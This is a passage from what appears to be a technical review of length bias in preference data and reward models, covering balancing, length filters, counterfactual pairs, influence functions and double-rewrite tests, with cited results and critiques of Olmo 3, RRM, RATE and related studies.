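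This was the only change that lowered the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy, but its effect on the policies varied. On WebGPT, answers shrank from 230 tokens to 139 with almost no change in quality. On Stack, they stayed the same length. On RLCD, they grew from 94 tokens to 112, even though the correlation had fallen from 0.67 to 0.43. A reward model that favours length less can still produce a wordier policy, so testing the reward model alone isn't enough to show that a change to the data has worked.

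Training on low-confidence pairs was less effective. Singhal and colleagues measured how strongly a reward model favoured the chosen answer in each training pair, then removed about half of the pairs, from which the model might have been learning an easy rule about length. The correlation between reward and length fell substantially only on Stack, where accuracy also dropped by more than 10 points.

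Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) developed the mismatched pairs further in *RRM*. They point out that if length always rose with quality, no one could tell from ordinary pairs whether people preferred an answer for its content or its length. Mismatched pairs help by breaking the link between length and quality.

For each prompt, the researchers bring in the answers from two other prompts, which gives six answers and 15 possible comparisons:

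- One comparison is the original pair.
- Eight compare an answer to this prompt with an answer to another, and the answer to this prompt wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
- Six compare two answers to other prompts and count as ties, which teaches the reward model that length and formatting have no value by themselves.

In the eight mismatched comparisons, the prompt's own chosen and rejected answers are each compared equally often with chosen and rejected answers to other prompts, so length doesn't predict the winner of these comparisons across the whole dataset. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs, it wins only about 51% of all comparisons that have a winner.

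A reward model trained this way from Gemma 2 9B scored 84.2% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary version. A DPO policy trained with the new reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary one.

This gain is large and, because it is corrected for length, unlikely to come mainly from longer answers. It shows that the policy's answers improved, but not that they became shorter. The data also still contains the original pairs, with their length skew. A reward model can easily detect when both answers are on topic, so it could learn to rank answers by relevance first and still rank the longer of two relevant answers higher.

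### Olmo 3's limit on length gaps

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a length filter used in a full training pipeline, where reinforcement learning followed preference training. The filter applied to the Instruct version, which answers without a long reasoning stage.

In some of its preference pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. In others, a GPT judge scored answers from several models, always including weak ones, and the developers used the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. They also added multi-turn conversations in which the two versions differ only in the last reply.

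Before filtering, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one by at least 538 tokens, or about 400 words, in about a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and by at least 564 tokens in about a fifth of the pairs from the large and small Qwen models. The developers say this is because the GPT judge tended to prefer longer answers and larger models tend to write more.

They then limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. They did not filter the rest, because they had found that longer answers help with reasoning tasks. This filter removes the pairs with the largest length gaps, but it does not balance length, since the chosen answer can still be the longer one in most of the remaining pairs.

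With the filter, the model's average answer became substantially shorter after DPO. The model scored lower than it did after DPO without the filter on benchmarks where longer working helps, particularly the maths tests AIME and MATH. It still improved greatly during DPO. At 7 billion parameters, its MATH score rose from 65.1 to 79.6 and its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 21.8 to 43.3. The developers accepted the lower scores because people almost always preferred the model with shorter answers in their informal "vibe tests".

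During reinforcement learning, the filtered model then overtook a model that had started with higher scores but without the filter. On most benchmarks the filtered model improved more steadily, while the unfiltered one showed earlier signs of instability. The final 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.3 on MATH. The developers suggest that a concise model makes better use of the limit on answer length during reinforcement learning, which was 8,000 tokens at this size. They did not test this explanation, and the advantage might shrink with a higher limit.

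These results are good evidence that large length gaps in the pairs contribute to verbosity in a modern model, and that removing them need not harm the final model. They don't isolate the effect precisely, because the developers tried several length limits with different learning rates and dataset sizes, then picked the best model for each limit. The models they compared may therefore have differed in more than the filter.

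### Counterfactual pairs

Unlike balancing and filtering, which only select from existing answers, counterfactual data augmentation creates new ones, usually by having a language model rewrite an answer to change a single feature.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to correct length bias in four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They made 1,000 new pairs by taking pairs from the models' training data and having GPT-4o lengthen the rejected answer. The original chosen answer remained the preferred one, so that further training on these pairs would teach the reward models not to favor a worse answer because it is longer.

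A test of the result compared longer and shorter versions of the same answer to each of 100 questions. People preferred the longer version about 34% of the time. Before the extra training, the reward models scored the longer version higher 60% of the time. The training lowered that rate by 15.2 percentage points, closing more than half of the gap between the models and people.

However, the reward models agreed with people on individual pairs only slightly more often than before. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a reward model disagrees with the majority of three human raters, fell by 3.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11, so there may have been no improvement.

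Both results can be true because a changed verdict can be right or wrong. If the extra training only switched verdicts from the longer version to the shorter one, about nine verdicts in every 100 pairs moved into agreement with people and about six moved out of it. The reward models favoured length less overall, but did not get much better at identifying when extra length was worthwhile.

The human labels limit what this test can show. The raters' agreement score for length was 71.9%, with a unanimous vote counting as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which implies that all three agreed on only about one pair in six. When people disagree this much, even a very good reward model will often differ from the majority. The same method reduced miscalibration by 22.7 points on vague answers, where the raters were the researchers themselves and agreed much more often.

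Scores on RewardBench stayed almost the same, so the correction did little harm to general performance. The study did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, so it did not show whether such a policy would write shorter answers.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generated far more pairs and did train policies. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Content-fixed versions keep the meaning but match the length of the competing answer, for example by adding or deleting filler. Length-fixed versions keep the length but worsen the content, for example by omitting details.

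When a reward model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, the researchers replaced A with A′, which had the same meaning but was about as long as B. If the model then preferred B, its original preference was due to length. They classed a pair as length-biased if more than half of such replacements reversed the preference, and 47% of the pairs were.

For these pairs, the new training data includes the reversed comparisons, such as B beating A′. It also includes comparisons in which an original answer beats a worse version of the same length. There are 412,286 pairs in all. The two answers in a pair are always similar in length, so length can hardly predict the winner.

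The researchers trained policies with PPO and compared their answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval's requests.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| PPO, same reward model retrained on counterfactual pairs | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

Retraining the reward model cut the average answer length by 45% and raised the raw win rate. A length-biased judge would have favoured the longer answers, so the improvement probably isn't an artefact of the evaluation.

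The reward model's own test results are less impressive. With retraining, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49% on Arena votes in which users had chosen a clearly shorter answer, and from 49% to 51% on the first version of RewardBench. Both final scores are close to chance. The new pairs evidently removed a preference for length, but there is little evidence here that the reward model learned to judge content instead. The policy may have improved because the SFT model's answers contained a lot of padding, so a reward that no longer favoured length was enough to help.

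Another weakness is that the new label preferring B to A′ comes from a reference reward model rather than a person. Kim and colleagues assume that a reward model's preference between equally long answers reflects their content, but this is doubtful when closely related reward models score near chance.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also uses a language model to write counterfactual answers. A causal graph of the attributes that make an answer good or bad determines what the model changes. Mismatched pairs vary everything about an answer at once, so they give less control over what the reward model learns.

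### Putting the desired length in the prompt

Some researchers add examples in which the user asks for a particular length. A short answer can then be right for one version of a request and wrong for another, so the model has to learn when length matters. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (ICLR 2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues use such a dataset to train a reward model to separate the quality of an answer's content from whether its length meets the request. They also adapt the method to DPO, and report that both versions reduce length bias and improve compliance with length instructions.

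*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a simpler method, length-instruction fine-tuning, which adds length instructions to existing preference data before DPO. These methods don't require a developer to decide how long answers should be in general. They help most when users state the length they want, which many users don't do.

### The cost of balancing

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) repeated length balancing on WebGPT with a different starting model, Vicuna-7B. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.51 to −0.11, and accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. Singhal and colleagues' reward model had lost nine points of accuracy on the same dataset, which left it close to chance. The smaller loss with Vicuna-7B shows that balancing WebGPT doesn't always reduce accuracy that much.

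The three-point loss is the net result of two larger changes. The reward model's error rate fell from 64.2% to 37.2% on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, but rose from 19.5% to 44.3% on the remaining pairs. Bu and colleagues call the second group "length-sensitive" because they think people wanted more detail there, and they conclude that balancing suppresses a legitimate preference.

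The labels alone don't support that reading. Some longer answers win because they are more accurate, and would have won at any length. The shift is also partly arithmetic. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would get almost every pair in the second group right and every pair in the first group wrong, so weakening that rule will tend to raise the error rate in the second group and lower it in the first. The loss in overall accuracy is a better measure of the harm. With other starting models, it was 3.6 points for Llama 3 8B and 5.7 for Vicuna-13B. On a set of dialogue pairs, balancing halved the correlation with almost no loss of accuracy.

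The policies provide stronger evidence that balancing has a drawback. The SFT model's answers averaged 198 tokens. The average rose to 261 with the ordinary reward model and fell to 125 with the balanced one. GPT-4o preferred the balanced policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 45%, with the rest tied. GPT-4o showed almost no length bias in Soumik's test, so the balanced policy's short answers probably left out useful material.

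In both studies, the reward model trained on balanced pairs slightly preferred shorter answers, and PPO then produced answers much shorter than the SFT model's. A reward model can therefore still favor one length in new answers even if longer and shorter answers won equally often in its training pairs.

Bu and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps all the pairs. Their reward model scores length and quality separately, then weights length according to the prompt. It was 63.2% accurate, slightly better than the ordinary reward model, and its correlation with length was only −0.02. The policy trained with it gave answers averaging 228 tokens, and it won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%. This supports the idea that the right amount of detail depends on the question, which balancing ignores because it treats every prompt alike.

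*BA-DPO* (2026) presents a version of DPO that learns how strongly to correct for length. On MultiPref, a set of human preferences, the correction it learned was 18% to 30% smaller than an estimate that treats every win for the longer answer as bias. A fixed length penalty shortened answers more, but it reversed the bias, so the resulting policy favoured the shorter answer. Neither method changes the preference pairs, but the result is relevant to balancing them because it suggests that some of the skew towards longer answers in human preferences is worth learning.

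### Other effects of changing the pairs

Balancing also leaves less data to train on. It can keep at most two pairs for every win by the shorter answer, so it must remove at least 11% of the pairs in WebGPT, 19% in Stack and 26% in RLCD. A fair comparison would use an equally large random subset of the original pairs, but neither Singhal and colleagues nor Bu and colleagues report one. A modest loss of data probably doesn't explain a nine-point fall in accuracy on WebGPT, but it could explain part of the smaller falls elsewhere.

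Training on fewer pairs can also improve a model. When Olmo 3's developers varied the number of pairs from the large and small Qwen models, scores on AlpacaEval and a test of logic puzzles stopped improving or fell beyond about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still rising at that point. A filter can therefore raise or lower benchmark scores just by changing how long the model trains.

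A length filter may also remove the most instructive pairs. Olmo 3 reports that DPO works best when the two answers differ clearly in quality. When capable models wrote nearly all the answers, GPT-judged pairs gave an average benchmark score of 55.4, no better than an older dataset. Ensuring that weak models contributed answers, and using the worst answer as the rejected one, raised the score to 57.4. But small models also tend to write less, so pairs with a large gap in quality often have a large gap in length. The lower mathematics scores after filtering could reflect weaker training data as well as shorter working.

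*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) describes an experiment that split UltraFeedback by whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter than the rejected one. DPO on the pairs with longer chosen answers behaved much like DPO on the full dataset, while training on the pairs with shorter chosen answers collapsed. The full dataset gave the best average score. Reversing the skew therefore doesn't fix length bias, and the pairs with shorter chosen answers seem to be useful mainly in combination with the others.

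Features correlated with length can survive any of these changes. Curci and colleagues found that pairs with almost no length skew can still differ in formatting. A policy that learns to add headings and lists will write longer answers even though nothing in the pairs rewards length itself. A reward model may also replace one superficial preference with another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

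Generated pairs have a similar problem, because a reward model may learn to recognise GPT-4o's style of padding and still reward other kinds. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both their training and test pairs, so their results can't rule this out.

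## Tracing the length preference to particular pairs and datasets

Balancing and filtering change thousands of pairs at once, so they show little about which pairs led a reward model to favour longer answers. Some researchers have looked for those pairs by tracking how a reward model scores each one during training. Others have estimated how the finished model would change if a single pair had more weight in training. A coarser approach is to train a separate model on each dataset and compare the lengths of their answers.

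### How scores develop during training

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD for five epochs, or passes through the data, instead of the usual one or two. At each epoch they recorded every pair's margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A positive margin means the reward model ranks the pair correctly, and a large positive margin means it does so confidently. They averaged each pair's margins over the last four epochs, leaving out the first because its scores were noisy.

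The reward models scored the two answers in most training pairs almost equally on average, and the margin between the scores hardly changed from one epoch to the next.

The researchers then grouped the pairs by average margin and found that length-heuristic accuracy rose steadily with the margin. The chosen answer was usually the longer one when a reward model was confident and right, and nearly always the shorter one when it was confident and wrong. The pattern was clearest for WebGPT, where almost none of the reward gain remained at a fixed length.

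Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs may have a disproportionate effect on training. Suppose a dataset has 900 pairs in which the longer answer wins half the time and 100 in which it wins 95 times. Its overall length-heuristic accuracy is 54.5%, close to WebGPT's. At the start of training all margins are near zero, so every pair has about the same effect on the parameters. If the length gaps are similar, the effects of the 900 pairs for and against length cancel out. The other 100 have the same net effect as 90 pairs in which the longer answer always wins. The model would then have learned from a tenth of the data a preference for length that applies to every answer it scores.

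Further tests on RLCD fit this account. When the researchers trained without the pairs whose margins were near zero, the overall pattern of margins kept its shape, so the few remaining pairs seem to be enough to teach the length correlation. But training only on low-confidence pairs, as described earlier, lowered the correlation between length and reward only slightly on RLCD and WebGPT. If the easy pairs were the only source of the bias, removing them should have lowered the correlation much more.

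The analysis is also partly circular, because the margins come from the same model whose bias they are meant to explain. A reward model that scores mainly by length will give a positive margin to almost any pair with a longer chosen answer, no matter which training pairs caused the bias. The pattern is good evidence that the models' confident rankings depend on length, but weak evidence about where that dependence came from.

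### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Let $d_i$ be a preference pair, $\ell(d_i;\theta)$ its loss under a reward model with parameters $\theta$, and $n$ the number of pairs. Adding a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to this pair gives new best parameters:

$$\theta_i(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(d_j;\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(d_i;\theta)$$

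The influence of the pair is the rate at which the loss on a separate validation set, $L_{\mathrm{val}}$, changes as $\varepsilon$ increases from zero:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{val}}(d_i) = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta \ell(d_i;\theta)$$

The last factor is the pair's gradient, which gives the direction in which the pair pushes the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how strongly the whole dataset constrains the parameters, and its inverse converts the push into a parameter shift. The first factor converts that shift into a change in validation loss. A positive influence means that giving the pair more weight would raise the validation loss, so the pair is harmful by that standard. Deleting a pair corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the formula also estimates the effect of removing it.

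Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this to a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. They trained only a small add-on to the model, but even this has 42 million parameters, so the Hessian would have 42 million rows and columns. They therefore used an approximation called DataInf:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( I - \frac{v_j v_j^{\top}}{\lambda + v_j^{\top} v_j} \right)$$

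Here $v_j$ is the gradient of pair $j$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The approximation replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses, each of which has a simple formula. The calculation then needs only dot products between gradients. Min and colleagues also compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers in a way that roughly preserves those dot products. For 100,000 pairs, this compression cuts storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24 gigabytes.

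### Finding planted length bias

To test the method, Min and colleagues added a known length bias to 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. In a fifth of these pairs, they made the longer answer the chosen one if it wasn't already, which flipped 6.56% of all the labels. Their validation set, Concise, had 2,629 pairs in which the original labeller preferred the shorter answer. Training on a pair that makes the model favour length should raise the loss on this set.

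The researchers ranked the training pairs by influence and used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the ranking separated flipped pairs from the rest. The AUC is the probability that a random flipped pair ranks above a random unflipped one. Influence reached 0.80, and compressing the gradients did not reduce accuracy. Four other ranking methods, based on the reward model's confidence or its internal activations, scored between 0.58 and 0.62. Influence also detected more flipped pairs than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same false alarm rate.

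An AUC of 0.80 still leaves many false alarms when flipped pairs are rare. To catch 80% of the flipped pairs, the detector also has to flag about 34% of the others. About 790 of the 5,500 flagged pairs, or one in seven, would then be flipped.

The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, which is to flag every pair with a longer chosen answer. This rule would catch all the flipped pairs, because the researchers flipped only towards the longer answer, but it would also flag well over half of the others. A rough calculation from the proportions in the study gives it an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70. Influence does better, so it must use something besides which answer is longer, but its lead is smaller than the comparison with the other methods suggests.

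The result depends heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues used 3,492 pairs in which the labeller had preferred the longer answer, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, so the same method now ranked the flipped pairs among the most helpful. The influence scores seem mainly to reflect whether a training pair matches the validation set in favouring longer or shorter answers. By choosing the Concise set, the researchers had already decided that favouring longer answers would count as harmful.

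The validation pairs also need to resemble the training data. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the better answer was shorter, the AUC was only 0.62. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real ChatGPT conversations and are much more varied, and a newer model wrote its answers. The small number of pairs probably isn't what explains the low AUC, since 50 pairs from the original dataset were enough for good results.

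### Harmful pairs in the original labels

Planted bias is easier to study than real bias because its rule is simple and the researchers know every affected pair. So Min and colleagues also trained a reward model on the original labels and examined the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on the Concise set. Four annotators, including two of the study's authors, judged these pairs and 100 random ones without knowing the original labels.

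| Pairs | Annotators preferred the rejected answer | Annotators agreed with the label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The harmful pairs had wrong labels far more often. In one example, a user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The chosen answer is a long description of an app for getting a jump-start, which does not help with a locked door, while the shorter rejected answer suggests roadside assistance. In another, the chosen answer to a question about US citizenship is a long, confused account of immigration procedure, while the rejected answer gives the main requirements in two sentences.

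These labels look like mistakes that a labeller impressed by length might well make. But the Concise set tends to select pairs with longer chosen answers, so a better comparison than a random sample would have been 100 pairs in which the longer answer won by a similar number of tokens. The annotators also agreed with the label in 38 of the 100 harmful pairs, so deleting them all would remove many sound judgments.

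Min and colleagues then checked their estimates for the planted bias by flipping the labels of the most harmful pairs, training a new reward model and testing it on both validation sets. The last column of this table combines the results from the two sets in proportion to their size.

| Training labels | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
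| With planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Most harmful 3.28% flipped | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| Most harmful 6.56% flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| Most harmful 9.84% flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Flipping the harmful pairs changed the reward model in the predicted direction, which supports the influence estimates. The model became more accurate where the labeller preferred the shorter answer and less accurate where the labeller preferred the longer one. Combined accuracy rose by only about two points.

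The accuracies are puzzling. All five models scored slightly below chance overall, although Oprea and Bâra's best text-only model ranked 72% of helpful-harmless pairs correctly. Even the model with planted bias was right more often when the shorter answer was preferred, which is the opposite of what a length bias would produce. The table is therefore stronger evidence that influence predicts the direction of a change than it is that correcting labels this way produces a good reward model.

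### Reweighting pairs in a newer reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used a related method on a larger scale. They trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset and estimated each pair's susceptibility, which is closely related to influence. To do this they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model. If the versions with a lower loss on a given pair also tend to have a lower loss on a benchmark, giving that pair more weight should improve the benchmark result:

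$$\chi_i = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell(d_i) - L\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the benchmark loss, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the sampled versions. A negative $\chi_i$ means that more weight on pair $i$ should lower the benchmark loss.

The benchmark was RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers to incorrect ones when their style varies. In its Easy comparisons the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one, and in its Hard comparisons the reverse is true. Wang and colleagues calculated weights that should raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Hard ones, then retrained the reward model with them.

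Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The overall average barely changed. On chat questions the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared, with both at about 66%, but accuracy on Hard coding questions stayed at 29%. The researchers had used this same benchmark to set the weights. On RewardBench 2, which they also consulted to choose settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

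Pairs with a longer chosen answer tended to get less weight, as expected, but the correlation between a pair's weight and its length gap was only −0.23, so length gaps account for about 5% of the variation in the weights. When the researchers set the weights by length alone, the model became more accurate on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones and lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2. A pair's length gap is therefore a poor guide to how much the pair contributes to the bias.

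The weights changed across the whole dataset partly because of the method, which minimises the sum of squared changes that should reach the target. This favours many small changes over a few large ones, so the wide spread does not necessarily contradict the idea that a few easy pairs are responsible for the bias.

The reweighting also lowered accuracy on Easy comparisons from 96% to 52% for harmless requests about sensitive subjects, which a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small group of pairs in which the rejected answer is a short refusal. A reward model probably learns from these pairs both that longer answers are better and that needless refusals are bad, so weakening the first lesson also weakens the second. Pairs like these can therefore be worth keeping even if they contribute to length bias.

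Both studies measure effects on a reward model's loss, not on the length of a policy's answers. A change in the reward model may not carry over to the policy. On RLCD, the mismatched pairs weakened the length correlation but made the policy wordier. The influence formula works for any quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters, so researchers could replace the validation loss with the score gap between a padded answer and the original. That would measure length bias more directly, but still only in the reward model.

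### Comparing datasets by the length of the resulting answers

Training on one dataset at a time avoids these approximations. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the widest such comparison, running DPO separately on 14 preference datasets and starting each time from the same 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model. The average benchmark score ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, compared with 56.8 before preference training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five widely used DPO datasets in a similar way. Both studies focus on benchmark performance and data quality, so they can't rank the datasets by how verbose they make a model.

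Answer lengths for a few datasets are available from other experiments. In the next table, the first three rows are DPO results from Singhal and colleagues, and the rest are from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*.

| Preference data | Starting model | Tokens before DPO | Tokens after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | AlpacaFarm SFT, 7B | 100 | 164 | +64% |
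| RLCD | AlpacaFarm SFT, 7B | 59 | 68 | +15% |
| Stack | StackExchange SFT, 7B | 203 | 248 | +22% |
| UltraFeedback | TÜLU 2 SFT, 13B | 262 | 372 | +42% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 421 | 422 | 0% |

The UltraFeedback rows show that a dataset's effect on length depends on the starting model. Training on the same preference pairs made the TÜLU 2 model's answers 42% longer but left the length of Llama 3's unchanged. The paper suggests that Llama 3 kept its answer length because Meta had already put it through extensive preference training. Llama 3's answers were also longer before DPO than the TÜLU 2 model's were after it.

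WebGPT and RLCD share a starting model, so they allow a somewhat fairer comparison. As with PPO, WebGPT produced much more growth in answer length despite its smaller length skew. Its training answers are much longer than RLCD's, so the model may have learned from the typical length of the chosen answers as well as from the length gap within each pair. But the researchers tested each policy on prompts from its own dataset, and the starting model already wrote longer answers to WebGPT's prompts, so the prompts could explain some of the difference.

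The second paper also trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, on two other datasets. After DPO on the helpful-harmless data, its answers averaged 250 tokens, about three times the length of the chosen replies that Park and colleagues measured. After DPO on TL;DR, its summaries averaged 54 tokens, about 1.4 times the length of the chosen ones. The ratio is smaller for TL;DR even though length probably predicts the label better there. Summaries may have less room to get longer than conversational replies.

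The cleanest comparison, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), is between two models trained on the same collection of answers with different preference labels. One model was trained on GPT-4o's judgments of which answers were better, and the other on a simple rule that preferred the answer from the larger model. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer, or some 30 to 40 words. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's length bias was the likely cause, but it doesn't measure that bias, and GPT-4o showed almost none in Soumik's test. Curci and colleagues found that the rule based on model size can also create a large length skew when the larger model is wordier. Still, the result is good evidence that the source of the labels can affect answer length even when the labelled answers are the same.

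### Why influences may not add up

Developers often mix several preference datasets, so they may want to know which one makes a model verbose. Adding up the influence of every pair from each source can mislead, because influence describes the effect of a small change to the full dataset, and removing a whole source is a large change.

Suppose a reward model has a single parameter, the extra score it gives to the longer answer. The longer answer wins 60% of the 1,000 pairs in source A and 90% of the 1,000 pairs in source B. It therefore wins 75% of the combined pairs, which gives a fitted parameter of $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Adding up the influences of source B's pairs predicts that removing them would lower the parameter by 0.40, to 0.70, but it would actually fall to $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The predicted drop is less than 60% of the actual drop because the influences are calculated using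 the curvature of the loss on the full dataset, and removing source B removes half of that curvature.

In a real reward model, sources can also overlap or interact. If training on either of two datasets produces the same preference for length, removing one may have little effect even though removing both has a large one. Wang and colleagues faced a version of this problem because their formula is reliable only for small changes in the weights, so they had to find a suitable strength by trial and error.

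The experiment that split UltraFeedback by length shows how strong such interactions can be, although it measured benchmark scores, not answer length. The starting model had an average score of 49.7. Training it with DPO only on pairs with longer chosen answers raised the score to 51.0, and training only on pairs with shorter chosen answers lowered it to 40.6. Training on the full dataset raised the score to 52.0, whereas adding the two separate effects would predict a drop of about eight points.

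## How trained reward models respond when only length changes

A reward model that gives long answers high scores may be responding to their length or to something that comes with length, such as more facts. Correlations between length and score can't separate these. A more direct test is to change only an answer's length and compare the scores of the two versions, which form a counterfactual pair.

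### Why researchers rewrite the answer twice

Language models write most counterfactual pairs, and they rarely make only the requested change. A model told to lengthen an answer may also correct its spelling or tidy its layout. Comparing the rewrite with the original then measures the combined effect of all these changes.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposed rewriting the answer a second time to reverse the change, then comparing the two rewrites. To test a long answer, for example, GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens the shortened version. GPT-4o wrote both rewrites, so both have the corrected spelling.

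The researchers checked this on film reviews, adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect its score. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two scores would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

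The algebra is short. Suppose a score is the sum of $a$, which depends on length, and $b$, which depends on whatever else the rewriter disturbs. Let $\xi_0$, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ stand for the state of those other features in a long original, its shortened rewrite and the re-lengthened version. The two comparisons give:

$$\text{original} - \text{rewrite} = a(\text{long}) - a(\text{short}) + b(\xi_0) - b(\xi_1)$$

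$$\text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = a(\text{long}) - a(\text{short}) + b(\xi_2) - b(\xi_1)$$

The method assumes that the rewriter's errors affect other features in the same way in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of length. If so, $b(\xi_2)$ and $b(\xi_1)$ are equal on average and cancel. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for length than for an opening vowel. A model may add facts or hedges when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one, in which case these changes won't cancel.

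Reber and colleagues then tested several reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. The usual comparison, which subtracts the average score of short answers from that of long ones, gave much larger length effects than double rewriting did. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This concern applies to any study that relies on correlations, although Singhal and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing answers to the same prompt. Even if the bias is mainly an artefact, a policy will still write longer answers to raise its score if the reward model favours detail and detail takes more words.

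### Reward models and people on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to compare reward models with people. GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, lengthened each answer, and then shortened the lengthened version. Four open reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the lengthened and shortened versions, and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between them. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers repeated the test with 100 questions for each of four other features: list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

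The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%, a gap too large to be due to chance. The AI judges also disagreed with people, most of all on length and vagueness.

A strong preference in a reward model isn't necessarily a bias, because people may share it. The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of the formatting pairs, a much larger skew than for length, but people preferred it about as often.

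GPT-4o may have changed more than length when it expanded the answers. In one example, it turned a sentence saying that exercise helps the heart, muscles and stress levels into a stilted one that recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions cortisol. The longer version adds information but is harder to read, which people may have disliked. Hu and colleagues' raters usually preferred the more detailed answers, but GPT-4 had written those in detail from the start, whereas GPT-4o expanded an answer that was already complete.

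### Comparing the models with their training labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to find out whether the reward models had learned these preferences from their data. For each feature, they calculated how strongly the difference between two answers correlated with the choice between them. Averaged over all five features, the correlation on the rewritten pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The features differed so much, though, that these averages are weak evidence about length in particular.

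The correlation with length was about the same in the training labels as in people's choices on the rewritten pairs. People mostly chose the shorter version in those pairs, so the training labels probably didn't favour longer responses overall, but the reward models trained on those labels did.

A reward model can therefore have a stronger length bias than its training labels, and an audit of the dataset wouldn't reveal the difference. Singhal and colleagues found the same mismatch in their experiments with WebGPT.

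One possible reason is that the labels favoured features that tend to come with length. When only one answer in a Skywork pair used a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, 54.4% of the time. The reward model may also have inherited a length bias from its base model. Or opposite length skews may cancel out in the sample. Skywork includes OffsetBias, a dataset that researchers generated with language models to counteract judges' biases, including length bias. Pairs like these could offset a length skew elsewhere in the data, but the reward model could still learn that skew for ordinary requests.

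### Newer reward models that penalise verbose answers

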